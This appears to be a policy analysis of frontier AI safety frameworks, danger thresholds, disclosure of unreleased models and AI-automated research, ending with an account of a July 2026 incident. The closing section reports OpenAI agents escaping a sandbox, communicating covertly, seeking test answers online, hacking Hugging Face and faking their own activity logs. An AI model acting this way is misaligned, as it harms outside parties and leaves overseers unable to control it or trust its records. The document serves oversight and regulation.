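| **Biology, lower** | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | Meaningfully helps novices to create known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of significant, but not severe, harm |
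| **Biology, higher** | Replaces the scarce experts that a well-funded team would need to make a new weapon as harmful as COVID-19 or worse | Enables an expert to develop a very dangerous new threat, or makes a regulated or new biological threat with no human help | Helps the same actors enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| **Cyberattack** | No threshold in this policy | Tier 2: automates whole attacks on fairly well-protected targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws. Tier 3: the Critical threshold that Astra met | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
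| **AI research** | Could replace all the company's researchers and research engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation | Part of "loss of control". Tier 2: matches an expert on long, complex tasks and can evade monitoring. Tier 3: beats the best experts on most complex projects | AI use makes progress substantially faster than in the past; at a higher level, AI can replace any Google team that works on AI capabilities, at similar cost |

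The companies agree most closely on the lower biological threshold. Anthropic and OpenAI both describe someone with basic technical training and a weapon that already exists. OpenAI's comparison with 2021 also matters because it sets a fixed baseline. If a company compared each model only with the best AI already available, every release would raise the baseline for the next, and a long series of small steps might never count as meaningful help. Google avoids this problem by comparing its models with a world without generative AI, and Anthropic's higher threshold avoids it by using the best models of 2023.

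Google's definitions are the hardest to check from outside because "severe scale" describes an outcome, and a tester would need Google's reference scenarios to work out which abilities would produce it. Google also sets a useful "alert threshold" below each critical level, to give warning that a model may reach that level before the next full assessment.

Anthropic doesn't specify in its main policy what level of hacking ability would make it add protection or delay a release. This looks odd because the company puts strong cybersecurity safeguards on Fable 5.2. It may define a cyber threshold elsewhere, since it covers California's definition of catastrophic risk in a separate compliance document.

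OpenAI's framework has no tier for cyberattacks above Tier 3, which Astra has met. The European code requires a tier that the model has not reached, so the company will need to add a higher one.

### Measuring automated AI research

The thresholds for AI research are meant to identify when AI starts to improve itself so quickly that every other danger arrives sooner. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling in the speed of progress. If AI normally improves ninefold in a year, measured in effective computing power, then doubling the speed would fit two years of progress into one, an 81-fold improvement. This threshold is much harder to reach than a doubling of each researcher's output.

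In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the threshold would not be crossed if overall progress stayed constant or slowed, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. It reasoned that the trend may continue if other factors keep cancelling out the gains from AI. That is a fair reading of the threshold's purpose, but it also means that AI could do most of the work in a laboratory without crossing the threshold, unless the models could replace the whole research staff. Anthropic has a separate threshold for models that could sabotage important work, which should cover some of the danger in such a laboratory.

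Google's threshold also depends on observed progress. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI is automating some parts of it. Outsiders have little chance of checking either company's conclusion because most of the evidence is internal. Each company could make its conclusion easier to judge by publishing its estimate of how fast progress would have been without AI.

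### Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2

In September 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower of the company's biological thresholds. A company can treat a model this way without proof that it has reached a threshold, as a precaution when it can't rule the danger out. OpenAI did this with Astra in August.

For a model at this level, Anthropic promises filters at least as robust as its first "Constitutional Classifiers", which screen the model's inputs and outputs. It also promises controls on which trusted users can skip the filters, rewards for outsiders who find jailbreaks, and security against theft of the weights. Outsiders can check some of these promises, because researchers can attack the filters on the public version and Anthropic has to record noteworthy changes to its protections in its next risk report.

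The higher threshold is much harder to assess. It concerns a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading universities, which would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred specialists to design and deploy a new weapon. A model crosses the threshold if it could take that team through the whole process. Anthropic placed Opus 5.5 below the threshold because it shared weaknesses with the earlier Mythos 5.1, and in November the company reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2.

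Readers can compare these judgements with the published definition and consider whether the weaknesses would stop a team of that kind, but they can't check whether better prompting or more training would remove the weaknesses. Judging Opus 5.5 by its similarity to the older Mythos 5.1 is also a problem, because any mistake about Mythos 5.1 carries over.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who reviews major AI releases, agreed in November that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, but he doubted that such tests would catch a step change in advance. Anthropic's history supports that doubt. Its first policy called for a safety margin, so that a model would remain below a threshold even after a sixfold increase in effective computing power. According to its log of changes (Anthropic, 2026), the company dropped the figure in October 2024 because it couldn't confidently predict such a margin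 with its techniques. It thought the danger was minimal while abilities grew smoothly with scale, and added that numerical predictions might become necessary later.

Even if a test shows that a finished model lacks an ability, it can't show how close the next model will be to having it, particularly if the ability depends on several skills and the current model lacks only one. A developer could partly make up for this by testing more often during training and by preparing the next level of safeguards before it needs them. Both cost money, which is wasted if a sudden improvement never happens.

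### Companies write the thresholds and can move them

The main changes since the start of 2025 suggest the Future of Life Institute was right to worry about moving thresholds, although not all of them weakened a commitment.

| Date | Change | Company's reason |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI drops its rule against releasing models above "medium" risk | A sharper focus on the most important risks and on safeguards in real use |
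| May 2025 | Anthropic no longer requires its standard security for dangerous models to stop sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, and jailbreaks are a likelier route to mass misuse |
| February 2026 | Anthropic ends its promise to pause regardless of what rivals do | A pause by one company could leave the least careful developers in front |
| April 2026 | Google DeepMind adds lower thresholds and raises its security standard for misuse | To act on significant risks before they become severe |
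| May 2026 | Anthropic rewrites its threshold for new biological weapons | To "better track the threat model of concern" |
| August 2026 | OpenAI starts to rewrite its Preparedness Framework | Models are reaching its top thresholds, and safeguards must cover training as well as release |

Anthropic's February change to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* matters most. The 2025 policy was a public commitment not to train or release a model capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, describes the original promise as one to pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures unilaterally.

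If a model crosses the AI research threshold, the company still promises to delay in two situations. One is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The other is when it has strong evidence that all the competitors who have one, or soon will, have good safety measures, and its own are worse. The company says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but the policy no longer requires a pause for a model that crosses only a biological threshold.

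Anthropic's argument has some merit. If a careful company stops while careless rivals carry on, the world may be no safer, and the careful company loses its influence. But a promise to pause was most useful as protection against Anthropic's own commercial pressure, and Anthropic could have kept the promise for cases where that pressure was the main reason to continue. The new policy instead requires approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by pointing to rivals.

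The rewrite also changed the trigger for AI research. The 2025 policy had a lower threshold for models that could fully automate the work of a junior AI researcher. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed it, but that ruling it out was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than the company would like. Two weeks later, the new policy replaced that threshold with the much higher one in the table above. Anthropic kept the main duty attached to the old threshold, which was to explain why its models were unlikely to sabotage its work. But it no longer has a threshold that would lead it to announce that AI could do a junior researcher's job.

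OpenAI's April 2025 change is harder to judge because the old rule was about risk and the new one is about capability plus safeguards. According to Fortune (2025), some experts praised the new version's clearer categories while others objected. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from the time, calls the new version clearer about how tests and safeguards fit together, but objects that it isn't much of a commitment because it doesn't specify how sure the company must be that the safeguards work.

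Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the same update stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI included manipulation again in May 2026, in the framework it wrote for regulators. The law had a limited effect. OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory, sets no tiers for it, and expects to rely mainly on monitoring after release.

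OpenAI began its current rewrite of its safety rules, covered in Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), just as a model approached the highest threshold. The company went on to designate Astra as Critical under the existing definition, so it did not use the rewrite to avoid the existing rules, which would have been alarming. The next model may be a better test, since OpenAI will presumably judge it under the new framework's thresholds.

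### When rivals lower the bar

All three companies may take other developers' actions into account. The Decoder reported in 2025 that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, as long as overall risk doesn't rise. If another company's equally capable model has weaker protections, Google DeepMind may count that as a reason its own release adds little risk.

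Each allowance makes sense alone, since strong filters on one model achieve less if attackers can use another. Together, though, they could lead companies to keep weakening their protections, even if every company acts in good faith. If one company weakens its filters, a second may conclude that its own model now adds little risk and weaken its filters too, which the first can then cite to justify its own weaker filters. A developer that relies on this argument should therefore have to name the rival model and publish the evidence that it is as capable and as poorly protected. Anthropic already promises a similar comparison in its risk reports when it uses such an argument, although it doesn't promise to name anyone.

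### Published reasons, advance notice or thresholds set by law

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they approach "defining and assessing thresholds" for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. Each company chooses which capabilities to set thresholds for, where to set them, how to test for them, and what happens when a model reaches one.

This leaves two gaps. First, a company has 30 days after a material change to publish and justify it, so it could raise a threshold, release a model the next day and explain the change a month later. Second, the companies have put their most detailed promises in voluntary documents. OpenAI's SB 53 framework is the May 2026 document, but OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for OpenAI's own approach, including practices that go beyond the law. Changing only the Preparedness Framework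 probably doesn't trigger the duty to explain.

Developers can also give little explanation for changing a threshold. Anthropic explained its rewrite of the threshold for new weapons in one clause of a list, although it also publishes a marked-up copy that shows every change. Readers can't tell from the explanation whether any existing model met the old definition but not the new one.

Advance notice would close the first gap. A rule could let a company tighten a threshold at once but make it wait 30 days before a weaker one took effect. Anthropic promises to publish each new version no later than the day it takes effect, so it can still change a threshold without advance notice. Companies and critics will disagree about which changes weaken a threshold. A simple solution is to make the company assess its models under both versions during the waiting period and publish any difference.

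A threshold set by law would be the only kind a company couldn't change. It would also make companies' answers comparable and remove the excuse that rivals have lower standards, at least where the law applies. But a test could stay in the law long after it had stopped working for newer models. Anthropic thinks its recommendations would work best if third parties decided which developers must make a case for safety and which cases are good enough.

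The most practical approach is for the law to define the broad capability and the duty it triggers, while an agency updates the tests. The lower biological threshold is the best place to start, because the companies' definitions are already very similar. A legal threshold for AI research capability would be premature, since Anthropic has revised its own definition twice since February. For now, it is better for companies to give notice and publish their reasons.

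### What would show that the safeguards are good enough?

A threshold's value depends on the safeguards it triggers, and companies describe the standard for those safeguards loosely. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Anthropic asks for a strong argument that attackers won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Google DeepMind requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A body inside Google then approves the safety case.

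Evidence for such an argument has to address at least coverage, or whether the safeguards apply to all the dangerous requests that matter, and robustness, or whether they hold up when a skilled person tries to get round them. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon treats the two separately, which is good practice because a filter can block every dangerous question about known viruses and still miss questions about toxins if it wasn't trained to catch them.

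Numbers on robustness need care. Suppose that testers make 300 independent attempts to break a safeguard and none succeeds. The true success rate could still be as high as about 1%, by the usual 95% standard (roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts). Even if the rate is only 0.1%, someone who tries 1,000 times has a good chance of getting through:

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63

Real attempts aren't independent, because attackers learn from their failures. The company can learn too, and ban the account after the tenth try. A low failure rate is reassuring only if the company also detects and stops people who keep trying, so the speed of detection matters as much as the strength of the filter. For its internal training runs and tests, OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes after its monitors flag concerning activity. If staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that it was a false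 alarm, they should pause the activity. An auditor could test those response times by staging an incident.

Replaying an old attack is weaker evidence, because engineers who know how it worked can easily be overconfident about stopping the next one. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) quotes OpenAI as believing, based on retrospective testing, that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the Hugging Face breach. That may well be true, and it suggests that OpenAI should have used those safeguards during its research too.

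The argument should also state when it would stop being valid. OpenAI promises to document the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate its justification, presumably including a new kind of jailbreak. A regulator would learn a lot from that list.

### Questions to require

Developers can answer most of these in public. Details of successful attacks should go only to a regulator or an auditor.

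- **Which dangerous capabilities would make you add safeguards or stop, and has any of your models reached one?** The answer should specify who the model would help, to do what, and compared with which tools. It should cover models that the company uses only internally, and "we cannot rule it out" should count as yes.
- **How close is this model to the next threshold, and how much could it improve before you test again?** A good answer gives a range and the reasons for it, so that readers can later compare it with what happened.
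- **Which safeguards must be working before you continue training, use the model internally or release it, and what will you stop if they aren't ready?** The company should name the person or body that can order the halt.
- **What evidence shows that the safeguards are adequate?** The company should report who attacked them, for how long and with what access, how many attempts succeeded, and how quickly it noticed. It should also state what finding would make it withdraw the model.
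- **Did you rely on a rival's weaker safeguards to justify this release?** If so, the company should identify the rival's model and explain how it compared the two.
- **What have you changed in your thresholds during the past year, and would any current model have crossed the old version?** The answer should cover voluntary policies as well as the framework that the law requires.

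## What is happening with models that have not been released?

California requires developers to publish a transparency report only when they release a model. So OpenAI did not have to publish one for Astra in August 2026, even though its staff were already working with the model and the company couldn't rule out that its cyberattack capability was Critical. Outsiders learned this only because OpenAI chose to announce it.

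Disclosure rules that apply only at release therefore take effect late. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, expect developers to be the earliest and most sophisticated users of their own models. The models they use internally will usually be more capable than any public model, and may run with fewer safeguards, especially during tests of their capabilities. One of the two models behind July's breach of Hugging Face was unreleased, and OpenAI had turned off the filters that its products use to block dangerous cyber activity.

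Some models may never be released. A developer might keep one as a research tool, use it to train cheaper models, or decide it is too dangerous to sell. A disclosure duty that starts at release would never apply to that model. Release is also when a developer most wants to find that a model is safe, because it has spent the money and customers are waiting.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and other organisations wrote to Senate leaders in September 2026 asking for more examination of models before both internal and external deployment. They complained that people outside the companies lack "meaningful insight into what these models can do". That is a little too strong, since Anthropic and OpenAI have published a fair amount about unreleased models this year, but the companies decided what to publish.

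### From the training plan to release

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to assess the risks of their models at every stage, including "before and during training", and to be open about how they did it. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) lists eight kinds of information that this promise could cover. Belfield says clearly who should see some of them, such as security measures, but mostly asks companies and governments to weigh commercial harm against public benefit. The table gives a suggested audience for each kind and adds two later stages.

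| Stage | What the developer could disclose | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Expected start and end of training, and expected compute | Exact figures for the government, a range for the public |
| Planning | What is in the training data, such as biological sequences, and how the company guards against tampering | Full account for the government, a short description for the public |
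| Planning | Expected capabilities, and any danger threshold the model may approach | Threshold for the public, reasoning for the government |
| Planning | Which teams and outside bodies will test the model, with what resources and for how many weeks | The public |
| Planning | Location, owner, power source and size of the computing cluster | The public, unless this would help an attacker |
| Planning | Physical, personnel and computer security | Details for the government, a statement that they meet the company's commitments for the public |
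| Training | How the company watches for new capabilities, and any that surprise it | Method in outline for the public, surprises for the government at once |
| Internal use | When use began, what the model may do, and which public safeguards are off | Details for the government, a summary for the public |
| Release | How the model and its testing differed from the plan | The public |

An agency can check several of these answers against each other. Suppose a company plans to train for 100 days on a cluster that performs 10^20 useful operations a second. 100 days is 8.64 million seconds, so the cluster could perform about 8.6 × 10^26 operations. If the company reports a planned total of 2 × 10^26, the agency can ask what the cluster will do for the other three quarters of the time. The answer may be innocent, such as a second project. Belfield suggests comparing expected capabilities with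 compute and data in the same way, because larger training runs tend to produce more capable models in a fairly regular pattern.

Naming the testers in advance may be the most valuable item on the list, and it is among the easiest. If a company has no launch date to protect when it promises outside testers six weeks, it will find it awkward to give them only three days later on. Belfield also expects little commercial objection, since companies often name their testers after training anyway.

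The list assumes that training has a clear beginning and end, but developers now put a model through further large training runs after the first. OpenAI's decision in August to hold back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, for example, was separate from any decision about the original training. Developers who file a plan before the first run should therefore update it before each later run that could add dangerous abilities.

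Once a company's staff start using a model, what it is allowed to do matters more than its size. An agency would want to know whether the model can change the company's code, start training runs or reach the internet, and who can stop it.

### California's confidential summaries

SB 53 requires some disclosure about unreleased models. A large frontier developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of "any assessment" it makes of the catastrophic risk from using its frontier models internally. The summary is due every three months, or on another "reasonable schedule" that the developer gives the office in writing. According to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, companies submit these summaries through a confidential portal, which also takes incident reports.

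The word "any" weakens the rule, because a developer has to summarise the assessments it makes, but the rule sets no minimum number, method or length. Other parts of the law help somewhat, because the developer must describe in its framework how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, and must then follow that framework. O'Melveny's *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025) notes that the state's attorney general can seek penalties for violations. But if a developer promised only to assess internal use "where appropriate", it could perhaps go a year without an assessment and have nothing to send.

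The legal definition of catastrophic risk further narrows what the summaries must cover. A company could leave out that a model had doubled the speed of its research, because that would not in itself be a risk of 50 deaths in a single incident. The public can't read the summaries to check for omissions, and some state laws also limit which other officials may see such material.

Arnold and Llerena point out that a duty of this kind can reward a company for not looking for problems. Two companies might have similar unreleased models. One tests every month whether its model can slip past internal monitoring, finds that it sometimes can, and has to tell the state. The other never runs the test, so it has nothing to report. Its record looks cleaner, and it also saves money.

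Minimum requirements for the assessment would remove most of that reward. A law could list the questions that every summary must answer and accept "we did not test this" as an answer, which would at least show officials what the company hadn't tested. Arnold and Llerena would also let companies combine and anonymise some reports so that nobody suffers for finding a problem. Anonymous reports are fine for learning about the industry as a whole, but an agency that may need to step in has to know which company has the problem.

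### Reports on fixed dates

Arnold and Llerena think the case for regular reports gets stronger as assessments focus more on unreleased models. They cite METR's argument that regular reports save time and remove the incentive to rush an assessment before a launch. A quarterly deadline stays the same even when a rival announces a product. Regular reports also cover models that companies never release, and let an agency compare several companies at the same point in time. Anthropic already issues risk reports separately from its model reports, including one in February 2026 and one in August.

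Quarterly reports alone can be too slow, though. OpenAI's first warning about Astra and the model's release could both have fallen between two of them. A company should therefore have to report urgent news separately, within days. Release reports would still be useful because customers need to know about the particular version they are buying. These reports could be shorter if the developer had already covered its company-wide risks elsewhere.

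### When AI helps to build AI

Developers' use of AI to build better AI is the hardest case, because nearly all of it happens inside their companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that full "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build their own successors, might increase the risk of people losing control of AI.

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" this work through international coordination. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, examined their case and found empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but much less understanding of how much this would speed up AI development or how dangerous it would be. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* reports that experts at a July 2025 workshop disagreed about how far the automation could go. Company records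 contain some of the evidence that could settle such disagreements.

Outside testing is becoming a poorer substitute for those records. In November 2026 METR reported that models are quickly getting better at the skills AI research needs, and that these skills are becoming harder to measure. METR rates a model by how long a skilled person would need for the tasks it completes half the time. On METR's tasks, which are mostly software, that length is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Writing tasks that long and paying people to attempt them takes a lot of work. Other parts of research, such as choosing a promising question, have no set answers to check against.

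Whether AI agents outperform people can depend on the budget. METR (2026) has proposed measuring an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people become better value than AI agents. It tested the idea on a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. An agent might easily beat people on a budget of $5,000 but lose to them on one of $500,000 because it had stopped finding improvements. A developer's report that its model outperforms its engineers is therefore incomplete without the budget.

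### What METR found at Anthropic

METR also studied the question from inside Anthropic, where a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use.

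METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence was a combined index of benchmark scores, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. That could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

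Faster progress could have causes other than AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. On the simplest reading, if progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without AI would have been 1.2 times as fast as before. METR thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

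Readers can't check much of what is reported about unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions and describe what was missing. But both organisations were unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence, so outside experts might have read it differently.

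Anthropic also gave the public a less informative answer than it gave METR. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said an overall factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

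The exact figure matters because a doubling in the speed of progress is part of Anthropic's threshold for AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thinks those models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's public sentence may have been true, but a central estimate with a range would have been much better, and it's hard to see how publishing one could have helped a competitor.

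### ARI's proposal

ARI wants companies to report on this work to the federal government. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from August, adapts the quarterly and urgent reports that companies listed on American stock markets already file:

- **Who files.** Developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training AI in the past year.
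- **When.** Every quarter, and within four business days of discovering a material change in how far AI has automated their research.
- **How much AI does alone.** The share of computing power that goes to autonomous work, in each of four categories of activity. Companies may add their own estimates, such as the human hours the work would have taken, but only as a supplement.
- **How people oversee it.** The state of human review, judged by a fixed test, and the share of autonomous outputs that a person examined.
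- **What a change set off.** An urgent filing has to report the gain in automation and any response it triggered under the company's safety framework.
- **Who reads it.** The government, in confidence. The public would get summaries only of the category on safety, evaluation and oversight, along with a government report that combines the companies' figures.
- **What happens to bad filings.** Companies must keep records that the regulator can examine. They face penalties for knowingly false statements or missing records, but not for a truthful disclosure or for an error they correct in good faith.

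ARI's test of oversight is the best part. It covers whether people can and do step in before the AI's work goes into wider use, and whether they have enough information to judge its safety. It also covers whether review rules leave people with real control, and whether the amount and speed of the work allow proper checking. Suppose AI agents make 10,000 changes a day and 50 engineers review all of them. Each engineer must check 200 changes in an eight-hour day, which leaves 2.4 minutes for each. The company could truthfully report that people review 100% of the changes, but it would probably still fail the test.

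The blueprint leaves the measurement rules to regulators, who would have to define a "material" change and "autonomous" work. It also keeps too much secret. A combined report could hide one company's sudden acceleration, and the public summaries needn't cover speed at all. OpenAI has gone further and called for companies to be required to disclose their progress towards self-improving AI publicly, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

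In October, ARI returned to the subject with a framework that would give the federal government more information about how developers use AI to build new models. At the time, a federal task force under Jay Clayton was shaping the government's relationship with developers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

### Which figures to ask for

Companies have started to publish their own figures, and each could mislead. The most obvious figure to ask for is the share of research that AI does. Anthropic said in September that Claude leads more than a quarter of the company's research and development work and collaborates on more than 90% of tasks (AFP, *Anthropic says AI systems moving towards building themselves*, 2026). Such shares depend on how a company counts tasks. If a model led 1,000 small repairs and people led the ten decisions that set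 the direction of research, AI would have led 99% of the tasks.

OpenAI instead measures how long its agents run. In mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every human workday, Fortune (2026) reported. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this means 24.8 hours of agent running time for each eight-hour human day, including the time of agents that other agents started. The figure rises when an agent spends all night on a dead end and falls when a better model finishes in half the time. The trend is more informative than the level. In June the ratio was still below one, so it more than tripled in about two months.

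Spending has a similar weakness. Help Net Security reports that by mid-August, OpenAI's median researcher using coding agents used more than $600 worth of AI a day, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000. Those amounts are based on the prices OpenAI charges customers, so a price cut would lower them even if researchers used AI just as much.

A rise in code output can overstate the gain in productivity. The Decoder reports Anthropic's figure that its engineers were shipping about eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026, but adds that the real productivity gain is unclear. Kwa, a METR researcher, analyses the figure with a model in which other work can be a bottleneck, though he notes that some colleagues disagree. If engineers used to spend half their time writing code, and each piece still needs as much planning and checking as before, even instant coding could only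 double their output. An eightfold rise would then mean that people do much less planning and checking on each piece. AI may have taken over that work, or engineers may be producing a lot of code that matters less.

Developers can easily survey their staff, but the results are hard to trust. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR's reasons included the sample size, the framing of the questions, and earlier research showing that people judge such things badly. The fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported from an early version of Mythos deserves the same caution.

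The estimated speed-up in overall progress is closest to what governments need to know, but it depends on the benchmark, the starting date and a guess about what would have happened without AI. A company should give a range, explain its method and recalculate past figures whenever the method changes, as accountants do. Otherwise it could make the reported trend look slower just by choosing a new index.

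Companies that publish figures on oversight should state clearly what those figures leave out. OpenAI's internal monitoring didn't cover reinforcement learning runs when researchers from METR and Redwood Research began testing it in 2026. OpenAI has since extended it to those runs for its most capable models. Before that, a company in OpenAI's position could have reported monitoring 99% of agent activity by counting only the activity its monitors could see.

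An agency should ask a company what share of its computing power AI uses autonomously, how much it estimates AI speeds up its work, and what share of the work people properly review. The first figure comes from logs and is the hardest to fake, though it doesn't measure the quality of the work. If AI's share of computing power rose while human review fell, and the company still reported no speed-up, the agency would have a good reason to visit.

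### Secrecy and cost

Anthropic said its redactions in METR's assessment were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The aim is partly commercial, but there is also a safety argument for it. If a company has found a much faster way to automate research, publishing the method could spread the danger that disclosure is meant to reduce.

That justifies keeping methods secret, but not headline figures. OpenAI published its figure of 3.1 without revealing how its agents work. A regulator could still see the evidence in confidence, but its files would attract thieves, so it would need security that matches the sensitivity of what it collects. It shouldn't collect model weights or detailed research methods if a ratio is enough.

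Some supposed secrets are also hard to keep. Belfield points out that satellite images can show a data centre's gas turbines or its connection to a power plant, and that a one-gigawatt cluster would make economic sense only for a frontier training run. Expected finishing dates are more sensitive, because competitors could time their own releases around them. Belfield doesn't expect competition law to be a problem if companies give such information to the public or a government rather than privately to each other.

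Cost is a stronger objection for small companies than for the large ones these rules would cover. Business groups called even California's quarterly summaries unnecessary. Belfield replies that companies already have the information for a training plan, and that writing it down costs a small fraction of what the training does. Estimating the speed-up from AI is harder because it may require new research. But METR's whole investigation at Anthropic took a small team the equivalent of a little over half a year of one person's work. A developer that spends billions on AI can afford that every year, and could send the simpler figures from its logs each quarter.

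## What has gone wrong, and who must be told?

An incident report describes what happened when a model did not behave as its developer had predicted in training plans and quarterly reports. In the best-documented incident so far, in July 2026, OpenAI models escaped an internal test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. A California official later concluded that the state's incident law did not apply to the breach.

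### The July breach

The trouble started two months earlier. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on May 12 an agent in a training run left a note for other agents in a place where OpenAI had not meant them to communicate. On May 26 an agent reached the internet without permission. An OpenAI team noticed both kinds of activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July didn't know how much the agents were communicating. Staff fixed the faults they had found, and OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests.

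By July 8 the agents were in touch again and had internet access. They were taking a test of hacking ability and looked for the answers online. From July 11 they ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data, though no person had told them to attack anyone outside the test. In *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, written for the news site Mission Local, Pho (2026) reported that around 1,200 agents found the message board they were using and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

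Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on July 16. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes more than 17,000 recorded events. The company had told law enforcement but didn't yet know whose model was responsible. OpenAI's security alert came on July 19. Its staff connected the activity to Hugging Face on July 20, and OpenAI disclosed this publicly the next day.

In that first post, OpenAI (2026) identified the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. A week later it added that the agents had also got into four accounts on four other services. OpenAI didn't mention the signs from May in either version. These became public in August, and OpenAI published its full technical report on August 26, the same day as an independent report by METR and Redwood Research.

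### Four kinds of critical safety incident

California, New York and Illinois all require frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident". Arnold and Llerena note that the three laws define the term identically. The table paraphrases the four categories listed by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

| Category | The July breach |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or takes a frontier model's weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury | No known death or injury |
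| A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm | Far below 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage |
| Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury | The agents escaped control, but without any known death or injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Doubtful |

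The first three categories require actual harm, which has strange results. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the most capable model in the world, the developer would have nothing to report under the first category until somebody was hurt. If a model escaped and deleted a hospital's records, the third category would apply only if a patient was hurt as a result. By the time anyone was hurt, the state would probably have already heard about the incident.

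California's legislature chose this wording late. According to the committee's September 2025 analysis, one of the changes made to satisfy opponents narrowed certain categories to incidents "that actually result in harm". A California Senate press release on the bill had described the duty as covering major cyberattacks and loss of control, without mentioning injury. Anyone relying on that description would have expected OpenAI to file a report in July.

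### Did the models deceive OpenAI?

Only the deception category could apply, because it doesn't require an injury. It has several requirements, and an incident has to meet all of them.

In July, Arnold and Llerena thought it was debatable whether the agents had deceived OpenAI or simply used every available means to finish their task. Public accounts at the time didn't show whether the agents had tried to hide anything. The August investigation strengthens the case for deception. According to Mission Local, METR found that agents left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their own activity logs.

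Another part concerns the test, because the law excludes an evaluation only if it was "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking in a closed environment, and Arnold and Llerena conclude that the breach arguably meets this part. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, which is too broad a reading.

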